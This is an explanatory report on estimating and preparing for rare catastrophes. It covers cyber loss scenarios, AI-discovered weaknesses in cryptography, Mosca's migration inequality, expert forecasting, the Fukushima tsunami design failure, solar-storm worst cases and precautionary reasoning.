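| Attackers disable city government systems | $23.3 billion |
| Extortionists take over industrial control systems | $11.6 to $34.8 billion |
| Attackers hit several critical industries at once | $24.2 to $47.1 billion |
| Hospitals lose their records and systems for two to three weeks | $6.2 to $62.1 billion |
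| Cyberattack blacks out the north-eastern United States (Lloyd's, 2015) | $243 billion to more than $1 trillion |
| Attack on the global financial system (Lloyd's, 2023) | $3.5 trillion over five years |

Henderson and colleagues cite a range of $0.7 billion to $35 billion from the 2023 paper by Eling, Elvedi and Falco. Eling's own account goes up to $62.1 billion, which is still only 0.3% of US output. The hospital estimate varies tenfold depending on how quickly hospitals recover, and speed of recovery also explains why the cloud failure costs so little.

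The cloud figure looks too low. A 2017 Lloyd's analysis put the loss at $4.6 billion for a large cloud interruption and about $53 billion for an extreme one. Real outages also suggest a higher figure. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports an estimate of $100 million to $1 billion in insured losses from an outage of Microsoft's office software in autumn 2026. If insurers pay 10% to 20% of the total, as Parametrix expected for the CrowdStrike outage, the Microsoft outage cost between $0.5 billion and $10 billion in total.

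Johansmeyer doubts the Lloyd's scenarios because they extrapolate so far beyond past losses. The $3.5 trillion attack would cost almost 50 times as much as MyDoom, though that figure covers worldwide losses over five years. The record does not rule out a loss that large. By the rule of three, 27 years without one are still consistent with one every decade or so, and no listed event stopped the world's payment systems. If MOVEit cost $2 billion, Henderson and colleagues' curve implies a $3.5 trillion loss about once in 1,000 years. That estimate assumes the curve holds for events 1,750 times larger than the largest in the data.

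### Has AI made the record obsolete?

All the estimates based on past events assume that the process producing those events stays the same. That process has changed before for cyber losses, which statisticians call non-stationarity. If the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list had arrived at a steady rate, the chance of 14 or more in the first seven years would have been about 1 in 1,300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence for a change, because the dividing year was chosen after looking at the data.

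AI systems that find flaws in software could change the process again. They might help attackers find a weakness in a widely used program and exploit it everywhere at once. They might equally help software makers and defenders, and Guy Carpenter reports that both sides are adopting new technology. Even finding and fixing a flaw first doesn't guarantee protection, since NotPetya spread partly through one that Microsoft had already fixed.

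Insurers and investors disagreed in 2026 about how much this matters. Much of the discussion was about Claude Mythos, an advanced cybersecurity model from the AI company Anthropic. *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence* (Willard, 2026) reports the calmer view of the investment manager Man Group. Investors in cyber catastrophe bonds lose money only when losses pass a set level, so Man Group can be right about the bonds even if attacks become more common. Losses from the Microsoft 365 outage, for example, were well below the levels that trigger a payout.

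The reinsurer Swiss Re is more worried. It studied the risks that 91 large US companies disclose to investors and found that the share naming AI and new technology rose from 40% in 2019 to 69% in 2026 (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). According to the study, "extreme cyber accumulation", meaning very many claims from one cause, is by definition too large for private companies to carry. This claim rests on a definition rather than a measurement, and the disclosures reflect what managers worry about, not how likely it is. One reason to share the concern is that, according to Eling, attack methods change so quickly that past losses are a poor guide.

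Falling insurance prices do not show that the risk of a catastrophic cyber event has become smaller. Howden Re's *Cygenesis* (2026) and Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* both report a fourth year of falling prices for cyber insurance. According to Insurance Business' *Cyber's great contradiction*, the price of cyber reinsurance, which insurers buy to protect themselves, fell by 32% in the January 2026 renewals, mainly because too much capital was competing for the business. The same article cites modelling in which a single malware event costs insurers as much as the whole world pays in cyber premiums.

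Insurers could see some effects of AI quickly in new claims. Henderson and colleagues found about 30 events a year that hit more than one organisation. If AI doubled that number, insurers would notice within a year or so, and an event 100 times the size of MOVEit would happen about every 63 years on average, rather than every 127.

A change in the size of events would be much harder to detect. Suppose that AI let each attack reach more organisations and lowered the tail exponent from 0.74 to 0.64. Events the size of MOVEit might be no more common, but events 100 times larger would be about 1.6 times as frequent. The exponent for 2020 to 2024 is estimated from at most about 150 events, so its margin of error is at least 0.12 in either direction. Because that is larger than the supposed fall of 0.10, even an unlimited record of later events would not be enough to establish with 95% confidence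 that the exponent had fallen.

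## A sudden break in widely used cryptography: a shock with no record

Analysts who estimate cyber losses have a few past catastrophes to work from, but no record of a sudden break in widely used cryptography, the mathematics that keeps digital messages secret and proves who sent them.

### What depends on a few standards

Most systems use public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key and a private key. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message or check a digital signature, but only the holder of the private key can unlock the message or make the signature. Working out the private key from the public one is possible in principle, but no one has publicly shown a practical way to do it. Since the 1990s, nearly all such systems have used either RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring very large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a related problem.

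When a customer logs in to a bank, the browser checks a signature to confirm it has reached the bank, then agrees with the bank on a secret key for the session. Chip cards can use RSA signatures to show a shop's terminal that they are genuine. Phones and computers install an update only if it carries the maker's signature. According to Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, Wi-Fi networks, cars and electricity grids also depend on cryptography.

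An attacker who could derive private keys could read messages, pose as the bank and sign malware as a genuine update. Flame, espionage malware that researchers found in 2012, did the last of these on a small scale. It passed itself off as a Windows update with a forged Microsoft certificate. Its makers exploited MD5, a method of fingerprinting files that cryptographers had known to be weak since 2004.

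A break in RSA or elliptic curves would be a far larger common shock. In the earlier example, half of the 1,000 firms shared one supplier, but nearly all firms rely on these two kinds of mathematics. Their rivals and cloud providers do too, so switching supplier would not help. The damage would also be harder to reverse than a grid outage, because leaked data cannot be made secret again the way a grid can be restarted.

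### Why there is nothing to count

Widely used cryptographic methods have failed before, but slowly. The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard in 1977, and critics complained from the start that its keys were too short. In 1998 a purpose-built machine found one in 56 hours. RSA has weakened gradually too. The largest RSA number that anyone had publicly factored had 512 bits in 1999, 768 in 2009 and 829 in 2020. This trend comes from faster computers and refinements of known factoring methods. Extending it suggests that the keys in common use, which have at least 2,048 bits, will be safe for many years, but it can't be used to estimate the chance of a new method.

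By the rule of three, about 30 years of wide use without a sudden public break is compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 10%. Even that limit assumes that any break would have become public, and intelligence agencies keep such discoveries secret. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA, the US codebreaking agency, knew of a powerful cipher attack that academics first published around 1990. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA also knew of the weaknesses that AI companies reported in 2026, and notes that only people with access to classified information can answer.

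Cryptographic methods have broken suddenly while still candidates for adoption. In July 2022 an encryption method called SIKE advanced to the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Within a month two researchers published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single processor core. Earlier that year another researcher had broken Rainbow, a finalist for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. These failures are the closest thing to a record of sudden breaks in widely used cryptography. But RSA and elliptic curves have survived much longer and closer study, so their failure rate is probably lower than the candidates' by an unknown amount.

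### The findings of November and December 2026

NIST ran the competition because a large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states, would break both RSA and elliptic curves. The replacements are called post-quantum cryptography. The two main ones, ML-KEM for secrecy and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

AI models began producing notable results on these methods in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data. Neither attack affected any system in use.

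On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattices themselves. The most prominent is a quantum algorithm for some structured lattice problems, the family to which ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), also published on 30 November, concludes that the attack is far slower against the current standards than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. Even against the smallest versions of the standards, the attack needs far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits.

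The algorithm means that enlarging each structured component of the standards would increase protection against quantum attack much more slowly than designers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead reach higher security levels by adding more components of the same size. The panel still expects improvements to the attack soon, but it is unclear whether any will reduce the computation needed to break the standards in practice. Other results in the same set strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are less efficient but may give attackers fewer weaknesses to exploit.

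A separate and more worrying disclosure came two days later, on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US offices announced in a joint press release that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The release named no algorithms and said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA also urged operators of classified systems to move to post-quantum methods at once. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice papers. He would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack needs a quantum computer.

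Also on 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's reported results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian points out that this assurance seems to cover only the published lattice work. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI partly addressed this gap in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, in mathematics that the post-quantum standards do not share. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

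| Finding | What it affects | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| July results | A proposed signature method; a weakened version of AES | Systems in use |
| Lattice results, 30 November | Long-run confidence in structured lattices | The practical security of ML-KEM and ML-DSA |
| Unpublished weaknesses, announced 2 December | Some cryptography in use, not officially named | The post-quantum standards |

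Outsiders have tried to work out which methods are affected. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the NSA's guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure much of the web, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought, and that RSA might serve as a stopgap. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and was briefed, advised people to assume that both are affected. Part of the evidence in the guidance is ambiguous. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the guidance tells operators to remove methods that the government had not approved, an instruction the NSA might have given without any new discovery.

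Cryptographers also use "broken" more broadly than other people do, to describe any method with a known attack that beats its promised level of security, even if nobody could carry the attack out. For example, a hypothetical method might be designed to take 2^128 steps to break but fall to an attack that takes 2^100. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish that attack, so the method would be called broken even though there was no immediate threat.

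The joint statement omits whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, which would help an outsider judge how many remain. If each found four and all four match, there may be few others. If only two match, a standard estimate of the total is 4 × 4/2 = 8, of which the companies have found six. That estimate tends to be too low, because both teams find the easiest weaknesses first. Separate discoveries within a few months also suggest that a third team could make them.

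Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed a "first look" at any later findings. If that holds, the public record will have more gaps, and outsiders will find it even harder to estimate the odds of a sudden break.

### How early to start: Mosca's inequality

Organisations cannot wait for a break before they react, because attackers can copy encrypted data now and decrypt it later. The NSA's release, which Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes, warns that adversaries are already doing so. The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this problem into a simple test. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years it takes to move to new cryptography, and z the years until someone can break the old kind. There is a problem if

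x + y > z

Suppose data must stay secret for 10 years, migration takes 8 years and the break comes in 15 years. Then 10 + 8 − 15 = 3, so some data is exposed for 3 years. The table shows the exposure of data that the organisation encrypts with the old method at different times.

| Year of encryption | Must stay secret until | Years exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Year 10 | 0 |
| 5 | Year 15 | 0 |
| 6 | Year 16 | 1 |
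| 8 | Year 18 | 3 |

To avoid any exposure, the organisation would have to finish in year 5, a decade before the break. This is why a NIST representative told AIwire (2024) that the work had to start 10 to 15 years in advance. Estimates at the time put a code-breaking quantum computer 10 to 15 years away, though the representative said nobody knew for certain.

Since z is uncertain, putting its average into the inequality gives a misleading answer. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the break comes in 10 years, a 50% chance of 15 and a 25% chance of 30. The average of 17.5 years suggests half a year of exposure, but the three cases give 8, 3 and 0 years of exposure, for a weighted average of 3.5 years. The results differ because exposure cannot fall below zero, so a late break does not offset an early one.

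Signatures need a different test. An attacker gains little by forging last year's login, so an organisation mainly needs to replace its signatures before the break, which means y < z. With the numbers above, it would have seven years to spare. If a usable attack already exists, z is zero and no time is left for either purpose. Valsorda therefore argues that replacing signatures can no longer wait, and Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

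Soghoian expects a rushed migration to be far more disruptive than a planned one, because changing the cryptography can take important systems down. CrowdStrike's faulty update showed that a change reaching everyone at once can itself be a common shock.

### Asking experts

Without a record, the usual source for z is expert opinion. The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, has published regular surveys by Mosca and Marco Piani since 2019. In the 2024 edition, 32 specialists judged how likely a quantum computer was to become able to break a 2,048-bit RSA key in 24 hours or less. They chose from bands such as "less than 5%" and "more than 70%", so the survey reports a low and a high average, which were about 19% and 34% for the next ten years.

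The organisation in the example needs to know the chance of a break over all 18 years, because a break at any time before year 18 would expose some data. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the survey figures would imply an 18-year chance of about 32% to 53%. The yearly chance will probably rise as the machines improve, so this range may be too low.

Estimates of the chance of such a break are hard to check. In 2015 Mosca put the chance that a quantum computer would break RSA-2048 at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. No such break has become public. Mosca's 2026 estimate implied a six in seven chance of that outcome, so it hardly counts against his estimate or against one of one in a hundred.

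The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a partial remedy that has been used to assess nuclear safety and volcanic hazards. Experts first answer questions from their field to which the organisers already know the answers. On the real question, the method gives more weight to experts whose stated ranges contained the truth about as often as they should and were not uselessly wide. This can expose overconfidence, but it assumes that skill at estimating known quantities carries over to an event that has never happened.

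The survey's questions also covered only quantum computers, while the joint statement of 5 December attributes the new weaknesses to the underlying mathematics. Even a perfectly accurate answer could therefore have given a planner too low a figure for the chance that RSA or elliptic curves fail.

### Forecasts that nobody can score

Forecasting tournaments try to identify good forecasters by scoring their predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the team that won a US intelligence contest that began in 2011, and found that some amateurs, whom he called superforecasters, were consistently accurate. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so a lower score is better.

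Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for events with a chance of 20% or 70% that resolve within a year, but it almost stops working for tiny probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives a break a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and another gives 1 in 100,000. In a year without a break, their scores are 0.000001 and 0.0000000001. The forecasts differ a hundredfold, but the scores are practically the same. It would take about 2,300 years without a break to favour the second forecaster by odds of 10 to 1. A tournament could pool many unrelated rare events instead, but that would test general judgement rather than knowledge of cryptography.

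The Forecasting Research Institute tried another approach to the problem in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, to estimate the chances of various catastrophes up to 2100. Because it couldn't wait that long to check the answers, it rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. This may lead people who reason carefully to converge on the truth, but it may also lead them to a shared mistake.

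The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, the median superforecaster put it at 1%, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The format of the question mattered even more for the general public. In a related survey, college graduates gave a median of 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of very unlikely events beside the scale. Most people have no experience distinguishing 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, so their answers depend heavily on the scale they are shown.

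### When the analysis itself is wrong

Very small probabilities usually come from an argument or a model, and the argument may contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined what follows from this in their 2010 paper *Probing the Improbable*, with the safety of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their main case. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

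P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning holds. Suppose that risk is one in a billion, but there is a 0.1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, in which case the risk is 0.1%. The possibility of flawed reasoning then adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the roughly one in a billion from the case where the reasoning holds. The total is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the reasoning is flawed.

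| Reported risk | Total risk, with the same two 0.1% figures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million |

Once a reported probability is below about one in a million, reporting a smaller one makes no difference, but checking the reasoning behind it more carefully can help.

A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and an attacker who tried a billion billion of them every second would have about a 1 in 11 trillion chance of finding it within a year. That figure holds only if no practical attack is faster than guessing. If there were even a 0.1% yearly chance that somebody found a practical shortcut, the risk would be about 11 billion times larger. Cryptographers know this and describe a method as secure against the best known attacks, but company boards tend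 to hear the claim without that qualification.

The weak point of the argument is P(X | not A), the risk if the analysis is wrong. A flawed proof can still have a true conclusion, and a critic free to choose this number can make anything look dangerous. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg give no general way to set it. It has to come from cruder evidence that does not depend on the failed analysis, and cryptography has a little of that in the sudden breaks of SIKE and Rainbow. An analysis can also overstate the risk. A solar-storm estimate of 12% per decade may be too high as easily as too low, but an estimate of one in a billion can be only slightly too high in absolute terms.

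A second analysis helps if it can fail separately from the first. The same is true of a second cryptographic method, and CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Suppose each method has a 1% chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. But if there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single advance defeats both, the total rises to about 1 in 900, mostly because of the shared cause. A hybrid of ML-KEM and an elliptic curve method also adds little protection if the elliptic curve method has already failed.

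Matthew Green, a Johns Hopkins cryptographer, raised the extreme version of that shared cause in July, in remarks that Willison (2026) quotes: AI could undermine all the hard problems that public-key cryptography could use. Otherwise, Green thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at attacking cryptography than the middle of a transition, when the world is choosing new methods anyway. Combining two methods would not help in the extreme case, and nobody has a record, a survey or a scored forecast from which to estimate how likely it is. CIRG's advice is useful for less extreme cases. It wants NIST to standardise more methods with different foundations, even less efficient ones, and engineers to build systems in which they can replace a failed method quickly.

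## Preparing for a chosen worst case: Fukushima, solar storms and insurance

Engineers, regulators and insurers rarely have a reliable probability for a rare disaster, but they must decide how high to build a sea wall or how much capital to hold. Most pick a worst case and prepare for that. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, the chosen case was far too small.

### How Fukushima got its design wave

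The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the plant in the 1960s on a coastal bluff about 30 metres high. It cut the ground down to 10 metres to make it easier to ship in equipment and pump up seawater for cooling. The pumps stood at 4 metres. TEPCO designed the plant to survive a tsunami as high as the one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960, which reached 3.122 metres nearby. Synolakis and Kânoğlu (2015) argue in *The Fukushima accident was preventable* that giving this height to the millimetre conveyed a false sense of accuracy.

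Japan had much older evidence. In 869 a tsunami, now called Jōgan, struck the coast north of the plant. A catalogue from 1974 gives it one of the highest ratings for Japan and refers to 19 earlier studies, although some people argued after 2011 that nobody had documented it until 2001. After the catalogue appeared, geologists found layers of sediment suggesting that very large tsunamis flooded the region about once every thousand years. At that rate, a plant that runs for 40 years has about a 4% chance of being hit by one.

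TEPCO raised its design tsunami height to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a new method from Japan's society of civil engineers. The regulator did not review the calculation or update the licence. In 2008 TEPCO simulated larger earthquakes, including a repeat of the 869 earthquake, and got waves of 8.4 to 10.2 metres at the coast. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (Acton and Hibbs 2012), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that the results indicated a 9-metre wave could run up the slope to more than 15 metres. TEPCO doubted the simulations and said it would pursue them with the engineers' society, but apparently never did. It told the regulator about the simulations on 7 March 2011.

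### Four days later

On 11 March a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut all six power lines to the plant. The reactors shut down automatically, but their fuel kept producing heat, and emergency diesel generators started up to power the cooling. About 45 minutes later, waves some 13 metres high reached the shore and flooded the site to 14 or 15 metres. They destroyed the seawater pumps and disabled all but one of the generators. Over the next three days the fuel in three reactors melted. More than 300,000 people had to leave their homes.

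Seismologists had expected an earthquake off this coast, but not one this large. Two months earlier, a government research body had repeated its forecast of a 99% chance of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake within 30 years. The magnitude 9.0 earthquake that struck released about 180 times as much energy as one of that size.

The Onagawa plant, owned by another company, was closer to the epicentre and met a wave of about the same height. Interviews with residents in 1968 and the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 had suggested a maximum of about 3 metres there as well. But the company's engineers also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, whose local heights they did not know, and built the plant at a height of 14.8 metres. The 2011 earthquake lowered the site by a metre, which left less than a metre to spare, and Onagawa shut down safely. At a third plant, Tokai, workers had finished a wall around the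 seawater pumps two days before the tsunami.

### Could TEPCO have known?

Acton and Hibbs concluded that the Fukushima accident was preventable. They blamed TEPCO for neglecting the historical evidence and the regulator for not being independent of the industry. According to BTW Media, the Japanese parliament's investigation also found the accident foreseeable and described collusion between operator, regulator and government. A review in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by PreventionWeb, blamed a "twisted myth" of absolute safety.

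The courts were more lenient than the investigators. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three former TEPCO executives of professional negligence, ruling that they could not realistically have predicted every possible tsunami, as Risk Frontiers reports. The acquittals of the two surviving defendants became final in 2025. Both conclusions can be right, because a criminal court has to decide whether particular people were culpable, while the investigators asked whether better methods and a stronger regulator would have exposed the danger.

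Hindsight can make the disaster look more predictable than it was, as it could in the reviews of chemical accidents. Acton and Hibbs write only that better practice "might" have predicted it. The strongest evidence is what people did beforehand. TEPCO ran its own simulation in 2008, and Onagawa's engineers had allowed for the old tsunamis decades earlier, so Fukushima was a grey swan for anyone who read that evidence.

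TEPCO could have protected the plant without predicting the wave height correctly, by moving generators and batteries uphill or putting them in watertight rooms, as some European operators had done after a storm flooded the Blayais plant in France in 1999. Nuclear engineers call a point past which a slightly worse event does far more damage a cliff edge. At Fukushima the damage jumped when water reached the pumps, and again when it reached the electrical equipment. Klügel (2016), in *Risk and hazard assessment of extreme natural events for critical infrastructures*, proposes a way to avoid cliff edges by including unexpected extremes in a plant's design without calculating how likely they are.

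### Britain's worst case for solar storms

For solar storms, British planners prepare for "reasonable worst cases" that an official expert group sets out with supporting evidence. The January 2026 edition, *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (Hapgood, Horne and Angling, 2026), describes the worst case for the power grid as a magnetic field that changes by 5,000 nT in a minute, in a single spike lasting one to five minutes, with an electric field above 20 volts per kilometre. Past changes above 500 nT a minute have been associated with higher risk to the British grid.

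Each entry also describes the quality of the evidence. One source for the grid figure is a single measurement of currents on a Swedish railway in May 1921. A researcher converted it into a field change by scaling up from a smaller event in 1982. Another source is an extreme-value analysis of European magnetic records from 1982 to 2010. The 5,000 nT figure is near the upper end of that analysis's 95% range for a 100-year storm, so unlike TEPCO's 3.122 metres, it already allows for some of the error in extrapolating from 28 years of records.

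The group focuses on 100-year events and considers 1,000-year events where there is good evidence of severe effects. International guidance is that nuclear plants should be protected against events that may occur only once in 10,000 years. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one event is 33% for a 100-year hazard, 4% for a 1,000-year hazard and 0.4% for a 10,000-year hazard.

Britain's National Risk Assessment has no formal lower limit on likelihood, but natural hazards rarer than 1 in 2,500 years, or 0.2% in five years, get a low score. Tsunamis like Jōgan, at about 0.5% in five years, would be above that threshold, as would Miyake events, the giant radiation storms recorded in tree rings, at roughly 0.3% to 0.4%. Both would still be far outside the 100-year focus, so someone would have to make a separate case for them.

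Hapgood and colleagues describe the hazard and leave protective measures to others. They also warn that one storm can disrupt several systems at once, and that these failures may interact in ways that are very hard to predict. A list of worst cases for each system therefore understates the worst case for the country.

### The American grid standard

In the United States the chosen storm comes with a legal duty. TPL-007, a standard from NERC, requires grid companies to assess at least every five years how their high-voltage networks would cope with a benchmark storm. A company whose grid would fail must draw up a plan to correct the weakness. The benchmark's peak electric field, in volts per kilometre, is

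E = 8 × α × β

Here β adjusts for the local rock, and α adjusts for geomagnetic latitude L, the distance in degrees from the magnetic equator:

α = 0.001 × exp(0.115 × L), up to a maximum of 1

At 60 degrees α is about 1, and at 50 degrees it is 0.31, which reduces the field to about 2.5 volts per kilometre. Britain lies between about 53 and 62 degrees. On the same highly resistive rock, the American formula would give 3.5 to 8 volts per kilometre for Britain, while British experts use more than 20.

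Much of that gap comes from how the two figures are defined. NERC averaged the field over areas several hundred kilometres wide, because the voltage of a whole grid depends on the field across a region. The British figure is a local peak, which matters more for the heating of a single transformer. The US energy regulator objected to relying on averages alone, and NERC added a supplemental event with a local peak.

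| Source | Electric field (V/km) | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| TPL-007 benchmark | 8 | Regional average at 60 degrees, resistive rock, 100-year storm |
| TPL-007 supplemental event | 12 | Local peak at 60 degrees, resistive rock |
| UK reasonable worst case | More than 20 | Local peak in Britain, 100-year storm or rarer |
| Map behind the US loss estimates | About 25 | Highest single site in the country, 100-year storm |

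Even the local American figure is about half the highest value on the US map, so definitions don't explain the whole difference. One likely reason is that β relies on an average rock profile for each region, but survey sites within a single state can differ enormously, as the Virginia results showed. A company could therefore meet the standard and still have a transformer where the field would be much stronger than it had planned for.

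### What protection is worth

Once planners have chosen a storm to prepare for, they still have to decide how much to spend. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a measure with the losses it should prevent. Oughton, Renton and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the economic benefits of space weather mitigation investment decisions*, applied this method to New Zealand's grid with help from Transpower, the grid's operator. In their worst case, the whole country loses power for three days and recovers over the next three. The estimated cost is between NZ$1.75 billion and NZ$3.58 billion, depending on the economic method.

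They compared protective measures using a smaller outage, centred on the South Island, that costs NZ$0.74 billion to NZ$1.48 billion. The cheapest measure is a plan for disconnecting selected lines, which would take seven engineers about four weeks to write. The next step adds "islanding", which separates parts of the grid so that they can run alone. The most expensive measures add devices that block geomagnetically induced currents, at NZ$2 million each.

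These benefit-cost ratios assume that the storm happens. The last column shows the chance of a storm at which each measure breaks even, which is 1 divided by its ratio.

| Measure | Cost | Loss avoided per NZ$1 if the storm happens | Break-even chance of a storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching plan | NZ$0.25 million | NZ$28 to 55 | 1.8% to 3.5% |
| Switching and islanding | NZ$0.5 million | NZ$181 to 330 | 0.3% to 0.6% |
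| Both, plus 12 blockers | NZ$24.75 million | NZ$16.5 to 34.4 | 2.9% to 6.1% |
| Both, plus 34 blockers | NZ$68.75 million | NZ$7.3 to 14.6 | 6.8% to 14% |

Estimates of the chance of a storm beyond −850 nT over 40 years range from roughly 4% to 59%. Switching and islanding are therefore worth buying even at the lowest estimate, and the first 12 blockers probably are too.

The case for the last 22 blockers is much weaker than their row suggests, because the ratio there includes savings that the cheaper measures already achieve. On their own, these blockers cost NZ$44 million and avoid a further NZ$94 million to NZ$152 million in losses. They pay for themselves only if the chance of a storm is at least about 30% to 50%, which is close to the top of the range. This calculation also ignores that savings decades from now are worth less than money today.

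Damage to industry could change this result. If the aluminium smelter at Tiwai Point lost power for more than about four hours, the metal would solidify in its pots, and replacing them would cost around NZ$500 million. Oughton and colleagues left this out of their ratios.

The switching plan has had one real trial, in the storm of May 2024. The highest current Transpower recorded then was 113 amperes, and its engineers calculated that the current would have reached at least 200 without the plan.

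### Precaution without probabilities

Taleb thinks some risks do not belong in a cost-benefit calculation. *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), which he wrote with four others, separates local, limited harm from ruin, meaning irreversible harm that can spread through a whole system. An average over many outcomes makes sense only for someone who survives to take the next risk. If an activity carries a 0.1% chance of ruin each time, a society that repeats it a thousand times has a 37% chance of surviving. On this view, an activity that risks ruin needs strong evidence of safety before anyone takes it up, whatever its expected benefits.

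Taleb and his co-authors do not apply the rule to small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from a reactor accident is limited and well studied. They would apply ordinary risk management to a plant like Fukushima.

Where the possible harm is limited, Taleb advises looking at fragility. In 2008, a plan of the Fukushima site was enough to show what a 10-metre wave would do, even though nobody could say how likely one was. Measures that work whatever the cause also don't require an estimate of probability. Spare transformers, for example, would be as useful after a fire or sabotage as after a solar storm. Hapgood and colleagues report that replacing a transformer in Britain takes one to two months if a spare is available and much longer if not, and that the grid operator now holds more spares.

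Every system is fragile to something, and no budget can cover everything. Looking for cliff edges identifies weaknesses, but it cannot show whether 12 blockers are enough or 34 would be better.

Precaution can also cause harm. Japan shut down its reactors after the accident and burned more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose. In a 2019 working paper, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that the higher prices led people to heat their homes less, causing about 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. The estimate depends on how well they separated the effect of prices from everything else that changed in those years. Still, a country that weighs only the risk it has just experienced will miss effects like this.

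### Weitzman's unbounded loss

The economist Martin Weitzman, working within cost-benefit analysis, reached a conclusion similar to Taleb's. In a 2009 paper on catastrophic climate change, he argued that the expected loss from a heavy-tailed risk can be infinite even though nobody can lose more than everything they have.

The argument depends on how much an extra dollar is worth to people who have become poor. In a common formula, its value rises with the square of the factor by which consumption falls. A dollar is worth 4 times as much to people at half their normal consumption, 100 times as much at a tenth, and 10,000 times as much at a hundredth. If the chances of those three disasters are 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, then value multiplied by chance is 0.04, 0.1 and 1. A disaster ten times worse and ten times rarer than the last would add 10. If the pattern continues, the total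 grows without limit, so society should apparently pay almost any price to save a dollar for the worst case.

William Nordhaus replied that this holds only under special assumptions, chiefly that the value of a dollar rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. If that value has a limit, the sum is finite. He also pointed out that the same reasoning would imply unlimited spending on other remote dangers, such as asteroids. Robert Pindyck showed that with such a limit, a heavy tail need not justify more spending than a thin one. Weitzman's point was that the answer depends on how the analyst treats the extreme tail, where there are no data, and he had not proposed unlimited spending.

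Few of the shocks covered here come close to meeting the conditions his argument requires. The largest cyber scenario, at $3.5 trillion over five years, is less than 1% of world output over that time. But a weaker version of his point applies, because the expected cyber loss changed almost sevenfold depending on the ceiling chosen. A planner should report the ceiling along with the average loss.

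### Warnings, stress tests and drills

A warning helps only if people have already decided how to respond. Fukushima's operators had about 45 minutes between the earthquake and the wave, and fuel damage in one reactor probably began two or three hours after the wave. Their instruments had stopped working, so they searched the plant for batteries, including those in their own cars, to get readings. Acton and Hibbs argue that emergency measures must be ready in advance, well rehearsed and possible with what is on the site.

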